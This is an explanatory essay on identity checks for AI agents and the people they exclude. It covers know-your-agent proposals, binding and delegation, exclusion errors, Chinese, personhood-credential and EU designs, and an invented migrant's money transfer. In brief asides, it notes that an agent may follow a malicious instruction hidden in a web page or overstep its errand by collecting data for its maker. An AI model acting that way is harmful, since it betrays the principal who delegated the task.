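# Identity requirements for AI agents and the people they exclude

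## Agents, principals and people without accepted identity documents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks, such as booking a trip, buying goods or filing a claim, for a person or organisation called its principal. Governments, payment networks and AI companies increasingly want every agent tied to an identified person or company, so that someone is accountable for what the agent does. Much of this thinking comes from banking, where money-laundering law requires banks and payment firms to check who their customers are. Banks have long experience with these checks, known as KYC (know your customer), and some honest people fail them.

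Josefina, an invented example, cleans hotel rooms in Georgia, in the United States, and wants to send $150 to her mother in Mexico. She reads Spanish and almost no English. She has an identity card from the Mexican consulate, a US taxpayer number under which she pays income tax, and a passport that expired last year, but no driver's licence or Social Security number. She asks an AI agent on her phone to send the money. The agent compares fees, picks an online bank, and tries to open an account in her name so that it can order the transfer. The bank refuses without giving a reason.

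The bank may refuse the transfer for several reasons, and fixing one does not fix the others. It may turn away all software, have never heard of the company that runs this agent, or be unable to connect the agent to Josefina. It may know that the agent is hers but not accept her identity documents. Or it may accept her but have no evidence that she ordered this transfer.

### What a gatekeeper can identify

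The bank in this case is a gatekeeper, a party that decides whether to serve an agent or a customer. Websites, payment networks and AI companies can be gatekeepers too. Four things lie behind the request the bank receives, and proposals for agent identity differ on how many of them a gatekeeper should know.

| What the bank identifies | In Josefina's case | What the bank learns | What it still does not know |
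|---|---|---|---|
| The software | The AI model, with its instructions and tools | Whether this is a product it recognises | Who is using it |
| The running instance | The one session that is handling her transfer | Which copy to block or trace if something goes wrong | Who stands behind that copy |
| The operator | The company that runs the agent service | A firm it can complain to or sue | Which customer the firm is serving |
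| The principal | Josefina | Who wants the money sent | Whether she asked for this particular transfer |

The difference between software and instance matters because one product serves many people at once. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance as the model and its basic machinery running for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same software can have different users and behave differently, so a bank may have good reason to distinguish between them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) further divides the software into the trained model and the configured agent built on it, and notes that a single configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. A certificate for one of those instances proves that a trusted process made the call, but does not guarantee what the process will do next.

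Neither the software nor the instance can pay a fine or appear in court. Otsuka and colleagues write that an agent has no legal personhood and that any legal identity it has comes from a human or an organisation. The operator or the principal therefore has to be held accountable. These are often different parties, as with Josefina and the company whose app she uses. Someone who runs an agent on her own laptop is both, so the bank has no intermediary company to turn to.

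### Proving, binding and authorising

Identity proofing means checking that a person is who she says she is, usually with documents, records or a face scan. Myers, Rodden and Shaffer (2025), in *Using Digital Identity to Support Access to Payments*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, divide it into three steps. The applicant submits evidence and enough details to distinguish her from everyone else. The institution then confirms that such a person exists and that the evidence is authentic. Finally, it confirms that the evidence belongs to the applicant, for instance by comparing a selfie with the photograph on a card. Staff can do this at a counter or over a video link, and software can do it remotely. The paper also lists vouching, in which a person or organisation declares that it knows the applicant. Unlike most methods, vouching can work for someone with no documents.

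Identity binding links an agent, or something it did, to a proven legal identity. Chan and colleagues compare it to the licence plates and registries that connect a car to a driver. They treat proofing as the first half of binding, but Josefina's case is easier to follow if the two are kept separate, because she fails the proofing and a better link would not help her. They also stress that binding need not make a name public, since a third party could hold it and release it only when, for example, a court case requires it.

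Even a perfect link between Josefina and the agent would not show that she authorised the transfer. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority that passes to the agent. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has long used the same idea. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) applies it to software. On this account, a user who sends an agent lends it her own powers, and the agent breaks the relationship if it goes beyond the errand, for example by collecting training data for its maker. If Josefina's agent sent $1,500, or paid a stranger, the payment would be bound to her but still unauthorised.

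According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a full record should name the agent instance, the operator, the human or process that gave the authority, the tools available, and the scope and time limits of the authority. It should also hold enough evidence to reconstruct events later. Only the entry for the authorising human raises the question of Josefina's papers, and it is also the entry most people have in mind when they ask who is responsible.

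### How many people cannot pass a standard check

About 800 million people worldwide have no official identification, according to the World Bank's newest data, cited in *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026). The figure was about a billion in 2017 and 850 million in 2021, and many publications still use the 2021 figure. The Bank counts adults using survey questions and children using birth registration rates, as its *Identification for Development (ID4D) Global Dataset* describes. Over half of the 800 million are children whose births are unregistered, according to the Bank's *Global progress in identification*. That leaves fewer than 400 million adults, the group that might want a bank account or an agent now.

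For agents, the number of people without access to a digital ID that works for online transactions may matter more, because agents work online and cannot present a physical card. Eichholtzer reports that more than 2.8 billion people, 1.8 billion of them adults, lack this access. Access also does not guarantee use. In Vietnam, 70 percent of people own a digital ID, but under 20 percent have used it.

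Using 2020 data, Myers and colleagues report that about 29 million US citizens had no current driver's licence and that "another seven million" had no other current government photo ID. VoteRiders' *Millions of Americans Lack Voter ID Documents Lawmakers Want to Require*, from a group that worked on the underlying study, describes the seven million as people with no current government photo ID at all. These people also have no current licence, so they are already included in the 29 million, and adding the two figures would count them twice.

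*New CDCE Survey Shows Millions Lack ID as Voter ID Laws Spread*, from the University of Maryland's Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement, uses a national survey from late 2023 to estimate that over 20 million Americans have no driver's licence and that 2.6 million have no government photo ID of any kind. The older figure of seven million is probably higher partly because of its wording, which included people whose ID had expired. The 2023 survey also finds that 34.5 million adult citizens have no licence or state ID card, or have one with an old name or address. So a check that accepts any photo ID would exclude a few million citizens, while one that requires a licence or state card with current details would exclude more than ten times as many.

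Josefina appears in none of the American figures, because the surveys cover only citizens. The worldwide figure measures only whether people have identification, so it doesn't show when someone has a valid card from one country that no bank in another will accept.

### How honest people drop out

People fail a check, or give up on it, for different reasons, and many face several at once.

- Some have no document, often because they lack an earlier one. Among adults without ID in low-income countries, 46 percent name documentary requirements as a reason, the most common answer in the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*. At least 90 of 175 countries require a birth certificate from everyone who registers, though at least 60 countries offer some alternative process.
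- Others have a document that the gatekeeper does not accept. Most US banks take a driver's licence, a passport or a state ID card. Federal rules are looser than that, as Myers and colleagues note, and allow other identification if it gives the bank a reasonable belief that it knows the customer. Josefina's consular card might therefore pass at one bank and fail at the next. Her position is getting worse. In the White House's *Restoring Integrity to America’s Financial System* (2026), an executive order signed in May, President Trump told regulators to weigh the risks of consular cards when they consider new customer rules, and named the use of a taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number as a possible reason for closer scrutiny. In November the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau proposed to bar that substitution outright, but WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial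 Owner Information Collection* (2026) makes clear that the ban would cover only the owners of companies that open business accounts. It would reach Josefina if she started a cleaning company.
- A genuine document may fail to match a face or a record. A selfie can look unlike a photograph from nine years ago. Names change on marriage, and addresses change more often for some people than for others: Americans aged 18 to 24 are nearly four times as likely as those over 65 to have a licence without their current name or address, according to the Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement.
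- The trip or the fee costs too much. In countries where far fewer women than men have ID, 47 percent of the women without one blame the distance to a registration centre and 35 percent the fees, as Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) reports. A day spent travelling can mean a day's wages lost.
- Some people could pass and are afraid of the record. In the same countries 23 percent of women without ID say they are uncomfortable giving personal information. Josefina's worry would be more specific. The May order affirms that banks may ask about immigration status where other signs of risk justify it, and WilmerHale warns banks that a later Congress or administration may examine whether they passed such information to immigration enforcement.
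- Finally, the gatekeeper may not want customers like her, whatever papers she brings. Hussein and Sweet (2026), in *Regulators issue new guidance on bank lending risk*, describe a series of US measures designed to push banks to drop customers who are in the country illegally without ordering them to do so. More than 20,000 consumers had lost their accounts abruptly in the months before June 2026, and experts whom Berry (2026), in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, cites see a response to the administration's immigration policies. That is their reading of the closures. The total does not show how many of those customers were migrants.

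### Why the same people have reason to use agents

Many of these obstacles are also reasons to hand a task to an agent. An agent can fill in an English form and discuss it in Spanish. It can operate a website for someone who cannot see the screen or hold a mouse, and people with disabilities are among the Americans least likely to have a current ID. It can save people a trip. Myers and colleagues estimate that 12.3 million Americans live in "banking deserts", areas with no bank branch within two miles in cities or ten miles in the countryside. An agent can also look up rules that people often get wrong. The Maryland survey found that 55 percent of people in states that require photo ID at the polls did not know about the requirement.

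This argument depends on people's circumstances, and it has limits for the poorest people. Using an agent requires a phone or a computer, and about 41 percent of adults without ID say they cannot buy a SIM card, according to the World Bank. They face an identity check before any agent can help them. Agents are most useful to someone like Josefina, who has a phone but the wrong papers. A strict rule on agents would do her little harm if she could easily do the same job in person, but it would shut her out of the service if an agent were her only practical way to use it.

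### Exclusion errors and inclusion errors

Any identity check can make two kinds of mistake. An exclusion error occurs when the check rejects an eligible, honest person. An inclusion error occurs when it accepts someone it is meant to stop, such as an impostor or a person hiding behind a straw principal (a real, verified individual who lends out their identity).

Face-matching software scores how alike two pictures are, and the gatekeeper decides what score counts as a match. Raising that threshold stops more impostors but also refuses more genuine customers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10,000 people apply and 100 are impostors. A check that stops 80 impostors and wrongly refuses 3 percent of the 9,900 honest applicants turns away 297 people. A stricter check stops 90 impostors but wrongly refuses 8 percent, or 792 people. That is about 50 more honest people refused for each additional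 impostor stopped. The ratio is so high because honest applicants outnumber impostors 99 to 1. Researchers have measured such ratios in real welfare programmes.

Any given check trades off rejecting honest applicants against admitting impostors, but a gatekeeper can sometimes avoid this trade-off with a better check. For example, a clerk who reviews failed selfies may approve more honest applicants while admitting hardly any impostors. Agents make it harder for honest customers to get through because they add steps. If an honest customer has a 95 percent chance of passing each of proofing, binding and authorisation, and the chances are independent, she has about an 86 percent chance of passing all three, so about one honest customer in seven is turned away.

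A gatekeeper's own refusal figures miss some of the harm because they leave out people who stayed away because of fear, fees or distance. They also depend on who counts as eligible, which people dispute. The May order treats financial services for people whom the government could deport as a risk it will not permit, so by its reasoning a check that turns Josefina away is working as intended. But the order did not require banks to collect proof of citizenship (Mueller, 2026, *Trump executive order to stop short of requiring banks to collect citizenship*), and the later measures encourage banks to drop such customers without compelling them, so a bank can still accept her. If the bank knows who she is and has no reason to suspect the transfer, refusing her because of the kind of card she carries is an exclusion error.

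## The case for tying every agent to a verified person

Many people who write about agents would say that Josefina's bank was right to want a name behind the request, even if it was wrong to reject her papers. They think every agent that deals with strangers should have an identified legal person behind it, meaning a human or an organisation that a court can hold responsible. This proposal is usually called "know your agent". A gatekeeper would verify the agent, identify the person or organisation behind it, and check what they have allowed it to do.

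### Why supporters want a name

An agent costs very little to start, and one person can run hundreds of them on rented servers in a second country and aim them at customers in a third. If one of them cheats somebody, the victim needs a person or company to sue, because software cannot be a defendant. When a customer brought a claim over what Air Canada's chatbot had told him, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024. The customer knew whom to pursue because the chatbot was on the airline's website. Someone cheated by an agent of unknown origin may have an equally good claim but not know whom to bring it against.

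Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, describe a legal attribution gap. Current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and that someone gave it permission to use a system, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether the authority behind it was valid. Blycha and colleagues want a registry that ties each AI system to one or more identified legal persons, with legal terms that software checks whenever the agent acts, and a way to withdraw its authority. They argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. That condition matters to their case because fraudsters have the least reason to register, so the pressure has to come from organisations that turn unregistered agents away.

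Blycha and colleagues also connect identity with insurance. Courts and legislators may impose strict liability, which would make whoever deploys an agent pay for the harm it does, however careful they were. Blycha and colleagues expect this risk to deter firms from using agents at all unless the firms have records that let them manage and insure it.

Anonymity also makes punishment a weaker deterrent. Someone who considers only the money will hold back from a $200 fraud only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds $200. With a $5,000 fine, that chance has to be above 4 percent. If nobody can connect the agent to her, the chance is close to zero and no realistic fine is large enough. Supporters tend to assume that real identity checks raise the chance substantially, but that is an empirical question.

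The commercial argument is that people trade more readily when they can recover their losses. Suppose a merchant earns $50 on a laptop that costs it $950, and loses the whole $950 whenever a buyer disowns an agent's order. It makes money only if buyers disown fewer than 5 percent of orders. If it could trace those buyers and recover half of each loss, it could tolerate about 9.5 percent. A merchant that refused agents before might then accept them, which would also benefit honest buyers. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that without a chain of responsibility, either people must confirm each step by hand, which reduces agents to ordinary tools, or society must put up with abuses such as fraud using cloned voices.

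Finally, anonymity makes it easy to carry out a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many by creating many accounts or agents. Suppose a bank pays each new customer a $20 bonus. Without an identity check, a fraudster could use 1,000 agents to open 1,000 accounts and collect $20,000. If each account required a different verified person, and he paid $50 to borrow each identity, he would spend $50,000 to collect the same $20,000. The check also makes bans more effective, because he would have to pay for another identity to replace a closed account.

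### Which person the arguments require

These arguments do not all require identifying the same person. A harmed party mainly needs a defendant who can pay, and the company operating the agent is more likely to be able to than a hotel cleaner who uses it. The merchant with the laptop is in much the same position. To stop a Sybil attack, a bank has to know that its 1,000 new customers are 1,000 different people, but it does not need their names. Deterrence does depend on reaching the person who gave the order, but a trusted party could hold that person's name and disclose it only when needed. China's state-run online identity service similarly keeps users' names from the websites they visit.

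So the case for requiring a named legal person is stronger than the case for requiring the principal's name. An operator that accepted liability for its customers' agents would give most victims someone to sue. It would then have a reason to check those customers and might turn some away.

### What the IMF note proposes

The proposal that has drawn the most attention comes from staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) says regulators need to "consider the implications of shifting" from know-your-customer to know-your-agent requirements, under which financial bots would have to carry verifiable identities linked to legal entities. Some press accounts described the note, published in April, as an IMF call for compulsory agent IDs, but it disclaims any attempt to prescribe policy, and its views are not necessarily the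 Fund's. The columnist John Thornhill goes much further in The Straits Times' *‘Know Your Agent’ will be the new rule of the AI age* (2026), predicting without qualification that every individual and business will have to know their agent.

Davidovic and Tourpe are firmer about other measures, writing that policymakers should monitor transactions in real time and keep logs of what agents do. The phrase "legal entities" also leaves open whether the identity should belong to the operator or the principal, which matters a great deal to Josefina.

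Davidovic and Tourpe are concerned that payment systems follow fixed rules, while an agent may respond differently to the same request on two occasions. They would therefore let the agent plan and propose payments but keep it away from the systems that move money. A layer of fixed rules in between would compare each proposal with a mandate, a digitally signed statement of who is acting, for what purpose, and within what limits. Josefina's mandate might allow one transfer of up to $150 this week to her mother's account. If the agent tried to send $1,500, the rules would block the payment whatever the agent's reason. This cap would protect her money without anyone checking her legal name.

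In their account, identity could also help detect fraud. Banks' fraud software looks for departures from normal human behaviour, which stop being informative when agents place the orders. Banks then need other signals, and a verified link to a responsible party is an obvious candidate. But Davidovic and Tourpe don't expect the link to settle disputes. When an agent invents a detail and sends money to the wrong place, it is hard under existing rules to separate unauthorised use from a customer's negligence, so a victim can know the name of everyone involved and still not know who must pay.

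### Know your agent as a condition of entry

Birch and Hoffart (2025) go further in *Know your agent*. They want companies to build digital identity systems that cover customers' agents as well as the customers themselves, and write that without know your agent "there will be no progress". Both work in payments, Hoffart at Mastercard, one of the card networks now building schemes to verify agents. They observe that agents which can click buttons and read menus can use a website as a person would, without a special technical connection. But an agent still needs authorisation to carry out a financial transaction, and Birch and Hoffart think authorisation depends on identity.

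That is a forecast, and an employee of a card network has a commercial interest in it. Birch and Hoffart also imagine agents using financial services on their own behalf, as "nonhuman customers". Other supporters, such as Lin and colleagues, reject that possibility for now. They compare holding agents themselves liable with treating them as tools bound to particular people or organisations, and they call the second the only practicable approach. They cite AI's lack of legal personhood and agency law, which attributes an agent's actions to its principal.

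### How Binding Agent ID would link a person to an action

Lin and colleagues built a prototype to show that such binding is technically possible. Most systems authenticate software with a cryptographic key, which works like a long password. The key proves only that its user has it, so it still works if someone steals it or replaces the agent's code. Binding Agent ID ties together the person, the code and the permission. In Josefina's case, the process would run roughly as follows.

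1. She enrols a biometric, such as her face, in the agent's settings. The agent compares anyone who tries to operate it with that record.
2. An approved institution verifies who she is and issues a signed digital credential. From this she produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof might show that her credential is still valid and that she is not under sanctions.
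3. With that proof she creates an entry for herself on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and that nobody can quietly alter.
4. She adds an entry for her agent. It points to her own entry, describes what the agent can do and how to contact it, and includes a code derived from the agent's program. Any change to the program would produce a different code.
5. When the agent approaches the bank, it sends a proof that the program now running matches the registered one and that its operator passed the biometric check. It also sends a credential showing that Josefina has permitted this kind of task.
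6. The bank verifies both. Lin and colleagues report that verification takes milliseconds.

The bank would have good evidence that the right person was operating the right software with permission for the task. It still could not be sure what the software would do, since a language model can misread an instruction or follow a malicious one hidden in a web page.

The design hides Josefina's name but not the pattern of her activity. Each agent's public entry points to its owner's, so an observer could see that one unnamed person owns several agents, and one mistake that linked her name to her entry would reveal that she owns them all. Hiding her name also means that if the transfer goes wrong, the bank would have to get her name from the institution that issued the credential before it could sue her.

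None of this helps Josefina unless an institution accepts her consular card or some other evidence at the second step.

### The law at the end of 2026

No general rule in force appears to require every AI agent to be tied to a proven legal identity. In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues still treated registration as a proposal and listed its legislative basis among their open questions. Payment law comes closest to requiring this. Davidovic and Tourpe note that most payment regimes already require an order to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. This rule is hard to apply to an AI agent with a broad mandate, because its principal may never have given an instruction for the particular payment. Still, because banks must also check account holders' identities, the rule ties many agent payments to a verified person. No comparable rule covers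 an agent that books a table or files a complaint.

In the United States, the most direct federal work on agent identity is technical and advisory. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper asks how to link an agent's identity to a human's when a person has to approve an action, and how to keep records strong enough that nobody can later deny having authorised an action. It proposes to demonstrate answers in a laboratory, using existing standards and commercial products, and to publish a practice guide, which would advise organisations without binding them.

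The project would begin with agents inside enterprises, such as software that manages staff calendars or reviews security alerts. Booth and colleagues deliberately left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. That order makes sense for engineers, since a company can control its own agents, but it means the project would not at first address the situation Josefina's bank faced.

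The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and its co-author Ryan Galluzzo was due to report on them at a conference on 10 November. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of that session, refers to the demonstration as still planned. Nine months after the concept paper, NIST had a project shaped by the comments but had not required anyone to bind an agent to a person.

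Vietnam has gone further, by a different route. In October 2026 its public security minister presented a bill that, according to Viet Nam News' *Public security ministry proposes new law to tackle online fraud* (2026), extended electronic identification from people to a wide range of things, including vehicles, land, software and digital services. The ministry said it was targeting anonymous SIM cards, fake accounts and impersonation with AI-generated biometrics. Giving a program its own identity does not by itself tie it to its owner, and the published accounts of the law describe no duty to tie AI agents to their owners.

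Dân trí's *Quốc hội luật hóa yêu cầu xác thực danh tính tài khoản* (2026) reports that in November Vietnam's National Assembly decided that social media accounts, bank accounts and accounts in several other fields must be authenticated against the holder's national electronic identity. The government will set the timetable. The rule applies to accounts, so an agent that uses one of them will be working through a verified person. Most of the law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *Luật Định danh và xác thực điện tử* (2026) in the government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ.

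### The exclusion objection and the reply

The objection is that compulsory binding would extend the failures of identity proofing to activities that require no identity check today. Josefina cannot open an account at this bank, but she can still look for work, compare rents and write to her landlord without showing anyone a document. If each of those tasks required a verified agent, her expired passport would be an obstacle to all of them. The billions of people with no digital ID that works online would face the same barrier.

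Supporters answer that the present situation already excludes people. A bank that cannot tell a customer's agent from a criminal's bot has good reason to block both, so someone who depends on an agent loses access. Verified identity would give the bank grounds to admit that person. Birch and Hoffart can therefore present stricter identification as a step towards "financial health for all". Davidovic and Tourpe add that agents could widen financial inclusion by helping people compare products and fees, but this benefit reaches only customers whose agents are allowed in.

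The reply is persuasive for people who can prove who they are and whose agents gatekeepers currently refuse, but it does little for people who fail identity checks. A government could close part of the gap by supplying the identity it demands, as in Vietnam's law. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Tiếp thu, chỉnh lý, hoàn thiện dự án Luật Định danh* (2026) reports that a deputy minister told legislators the state would automatically create electronic identities for people whose records are complete and accurate, so that they need not register. The law also includes a non-discrimination principle and allows paper documents where electronic authentication is not possible.

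Automatic enrolment misses people whose records are absent or wrong, and they are often the same people who lack documents. The paper alternative helps a person at a counter but not an agent applying online. Supporters can fairly say that these are faults in the proofing, and that the remedy is to accept more kinds of evidence, such as Josefina's consular card or a trusted organisation vouching for her. But binding and wider proofing are separate decisions, often made by different bodies. If a regulator makes binding compulsory before banks accept such evidence, Josefina can't use her agent until they do.

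## The case for verifying the person but hiding the name

A website can know that a verified person stands behind an agent without knowing who that person is. People who favour this approach accept much of the argument for binding but object to giving the person's name to every shop, landlord and platform the agent visits. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) separates association, which ties an agent to a legally responsible person, from disclosure, which reveals who that person is. A hotel that takes a booking from an agent wants to be able to reach someone if the guest wrecks the room, but it doesn't need the name before then.

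Someone who uses an agent for a year may deal with hundreds of companies, and each one that holds her name can leak it, sell it or use it against her. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, and they doubt that identity binding suits every use of agents.

The idea is older than AI agents. As He and colleagues recount, the cryptographer David Chaum argued in 1985 that payment and other transaction systems could prevent abuse without identifying everyone. In 1998 Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank described identity escrow, in which a trusted party verifies a person and discloses the name only under set legal conditions. Internet providers already do something similar when they tell criminal investigators which customer used a particular connection.

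Modern designs differ mainly in who can recover the person's name. In China's system for agents, the state can. Personhood credentials can work without anyone being able to recover it, and the European Union's identity wallet lets users decide what to reveal.

### China's split between two agencies

The Chinese system belongs to the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency. It relies on an online identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry. He et al., who come from the company that co-developed the system and from state bodies involved in it, call the arrangement split-knowledge binding. Suppose a shopkeeper in Chengdu wants an agent to order stock from wholesalers.

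1. She opens the Center's application, which sends her to the police ministry's service. The ministry checks who she is, partly with a face scan.
2. The ministry sends the Center a confirmation and a reference number, but no name. The Center would get the same number for her every time, while any other organisation would get a different one. Two organisations therefore can't match their records by comparing numbers.
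3. She installs the Center's connecting software on her own computer or phone. Her agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and registers the public one with the Center. The Center then issues a signed credential, which shows that the agent has a verified person behind it without naming her. The national internet registry gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.
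4. When the agent contacts a wholesaler that requires accountability, it produces a fresh proof from the credential. The wholesaler checks the proof and keeps a record of it.
5. If the agent commits fraud, a legal authority orders the Center to surrender the reference number for that agent. It then orders the ministry to say whose number it is.

| Who | What they hold | What they cannot tell on their own |
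|---|---|---|
| Police ministry | Her name and reference number | Which agents are hers |
| State Information Center | Her reference number and her agents' keys and addresses | Her name |
| Internet registry | The agent's address, public key and current location online | Who is behind it |
| Wholesaler | The agent's address and the proofs from past orders | Her name, or which other agents are hers |
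| Legal authority that compels both agencies | The agent and her name | Whether she gave the order or is a straw principal |

A person would need only one identity check however many agents she adds, though she would have to link each new one deliberately. A company that wants to link an agent goes through the state's register of organisations instead of a face scan.

He and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the system was working in internal tests and would open to the public in the third quarter. No public notice of a launch seems to have appeared by early December, and their paper reports no measurements. They promise to publish the number of agents and principals, the number of times authorities traced someone, and at least one frank account of a failure. Some figures may appear only as broad ranges, because the government restricts the data. They also warn that a count of zero traces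 could mean either that the system deters misuse or that few people use it. Their list omits the share of applicants the face scan refuses, which would show how many people the design shuts out.

Other Chinese schemes are easy to mistake for this one, but they give agents traceable identities, and their progress is not evidence that the split between the police ministry and the State Information Center is in public use. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reported on a national standard in June. A month later, 王 and 夏 (2026), in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, a report for the state broadcaster, counted more than 2,000 identity codes issued under that standard to agents in priority industries. According to 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*, a state research academy for telecommunications has opened its own agent identity network to outside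 users.

### Protection from companies and from the state

The split protects the shopkeeper from companies, because a wholesaler that never had her name can't leak or sell it. A thief would have to break into both the ministry and the Center to match names to agents, whereas a single database would hold both. An official who wants to identify her also has to send an order to each agency, and each can keep a record.

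The split between the two agencies protects her much less against the state, because the same government can compel both. He and colleagues acknowledge this. No technical control stops an improper order, and nobody tells the person that the authorities have identified her. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to see who was traced and why. The Center can also see that a dozen agents share one reference number, so it holds a nameless profile of everything they are registered to do, and one order to the ministry would attach her name to it.

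Cryptography could protect names better by splitting a key among five bodies and requiring any three of them to recover a name, so two corrupt agencies could not do it by themselves. He and his colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better, but answer that it would mean rebuilding the national identity service and that the state would appoint the key-holders anyway. A government that wanted a real check could give some of the key parts to courts or independent bodies, which weakens the second objection.

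They think identity escrow suits places where people have more to fear from companies than from the state, and where courts restrain in practice the authorities that trace people. Where courts don't, their advice is "do not deploy escrow here". They decline to say whether China meets these conditions, leaving that to separate legal analysis. They built the system, and the lead author's company holds shares in the venture that runs it, so that analysis wouldn't carry much weight unless someone else did it.

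The test also gives an awkward result for Josefina, who worries that a record could reach immigration enforcement. An American copy of this design would hide her name from companies but leave it with the government.

Hiding the name also hurts victims. A wholesaler cheated by an agent can't find out whom to sue unless it persuades an authority to open a trace, and an authority may not bother over a $60 loss. He and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that any power that let victims unmask people would also help companies that want to exploit those people's identities. That is a fair reply, but it weakens the argument that binding helps victims get compensation, because merchants gain little from the possibility of a trace if small losses never lead to one.

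No identity system can hide what an agent's behaviour reveals. An agent that books one family's dental appointments reveals which family it works for. The agent also has the same address everywhere, so services that pool their records could assemble a detailed history of its activity even if none of them knew the owner's name.

### Personhood credentials

An anonymous credential, which researchers have worked on since the 1980s, is a cryptographic proof of a fact about someone, such as being over 18, that does not reveal who they are. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a kind that proves only that the holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. They were mainly concerned about AI that can pass for a human online and run thousands of fake accounts cheaply. Several of the group worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive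 co-founded the company behind World ID, a related system that scans people's irises. They disclose the connection and endorse no particular system.

These systems involve a user, an issuer and a service provider such as a website. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later paper on designing them around their users, describes the same three parties. Each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and the credential must not allow anyone to track her from one website to another.

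1. **Issuing.** The issuer, perhaps a government or a charity, checks that the applicant is a real person it has not served before. Her phone creates a pair of keys, and the issuer lets her add one public key to its list of valid ones. The private key stays on her phone. The issuer can record that someone has used a particular passport to enrol without recording which key that person added, so it may be unable to say later whose key is whose.
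2. **Showing.** When a website asks for proof, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the private key for some public key on the list. The website learns that she has a valid credential and does not learn which one.
3. **Counting.** The phone also computes a code from her private key and the website's name, using a function that is easy to run forwards and practically impossible to reverse. She always produces the same code at the same website, so the site notices if she tries to open a second account. At any other website she produces a different code, so the two sites can't link her accounts even if they and the issuer work together.
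4. **Renewing.** The credential expires, or she has to show again that it is hers, which makes a stolen or sold credential less useful.

The principal can then use her credential to vouch for an agent. A second-hand marketplace would know that a real person was behind the agent selling a bicycle. It could also see that three agents bidding on the bicycle belonged to the same unnamed person, who might be the seller trying to push up the price. If an agent cheated a buyer and its principal did nothing about it, the marketplace could suspend her code, and she could not return with a new agent under the same credential.

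Suspending a user is different from suing them. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a lawsuit needs an identifiable principal, which the credential alone does not provide. Suspension will deter a seller who earns $500 a month on the marketplace from a $200 fraud, but it will do little to deter someone who plans to take $200 and never return. A designer could give victims someone to sue by adding identity escrow. According to He and colleagues, a scheme that Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published in 2001 included an optional manager who could recover a user's identity when rules required it. Users would have to trust that manager.

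Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a single one could dictate terms to everybody. But more issuers mean more accounts per person. In the earlier example of the $20 sign-up bonus, the fraud lost money because each account required a separate borrowed identity, at $50 each. Suppose the bank accepts credentials from three issuers and allows each person one account per issuer. If everyone who lends an identity enrols with all three and still charges $50, the fraudster gets three accounts and $60 in bonuses from each lender. To open 1,000 accounts, he would pay 334 people a total of $16,700 and collect $20,000. The limit still holds someone who has only his own identity to three accounts. Whether it stops someone who can buy identities depends on the prices and on how many issuers the bank accepts.

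### Wallets under the EU's digital identity law

The European Union's 2024 regulation on digital identity, often called eIDAS 2.0, requires each member state to offer people a digital identity wallet by around the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds signed credentials, such as an identity card, a driving licence or a diploma. A website asks for particular facts, the app displays the request, and the user approves or refuses it. An online wine shop could learn only that a customer is over 18. The regulation also bars services from refusing a pseudonym where no law requires them to identify the customer. A bank could still require a customer's name to open an account.

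The regulation was written for people and businesses dealing with services directly, and He et al. point out that it provides no way of binding an agent. They see three problems with using wallets to do this. A user may choose to disclose nothing, which leaves victims with no one to pursue. An agent may make thousands of decisions, and users won't want to approve a disclosure for each one. And if a user refuses to cooperate after a fraud, the wallet gives a court no built-in way to obtain her name.

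Standing instructions could reduce the need for repeated approvals. For example, a traveller might allow her agent to tell any hotel this week that she is an adult and lives in Spain. Her freedom to disclose nothing is also limited, because a hotel can turn her away if she uses it. If most hotels demanded a legal name, she could keep hers private only by not travelling.

The wallet's protection against tracking depends partly on law. The regulation forbids issuers to track how people use their credentials unless the user agrees. But He and colleagues observe that current formats show the same issuer signature each time someone presents the same credential. If a wine shop shared its records with the government office that issued the credential, the office could recognise its signature and work out who bought the wine. The shop and the office would be breaking the rule, but the technology would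 not stop them. He and colleagues are defending a competing design, though it also depends on legal restraint.

### People who cannot enrol

Hiding a name limits what a gatekeeper learns about people who have enrolled, but it doesn't make enrolment easier. A design can therefore protect privacy well and still provide poor access. A credential that reveals nothing about its holder but requires a valid passport excludes everyone without a passport, just as requiring a photocopy of the passport would.

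Better privacy gives access to some people who have the right papers but stay away because they fear being recorded. A credential that hides their names from websites may persuade them to enrol if they trust the issuer. It does not help people who have no papers or whose papers the issuer rejects.

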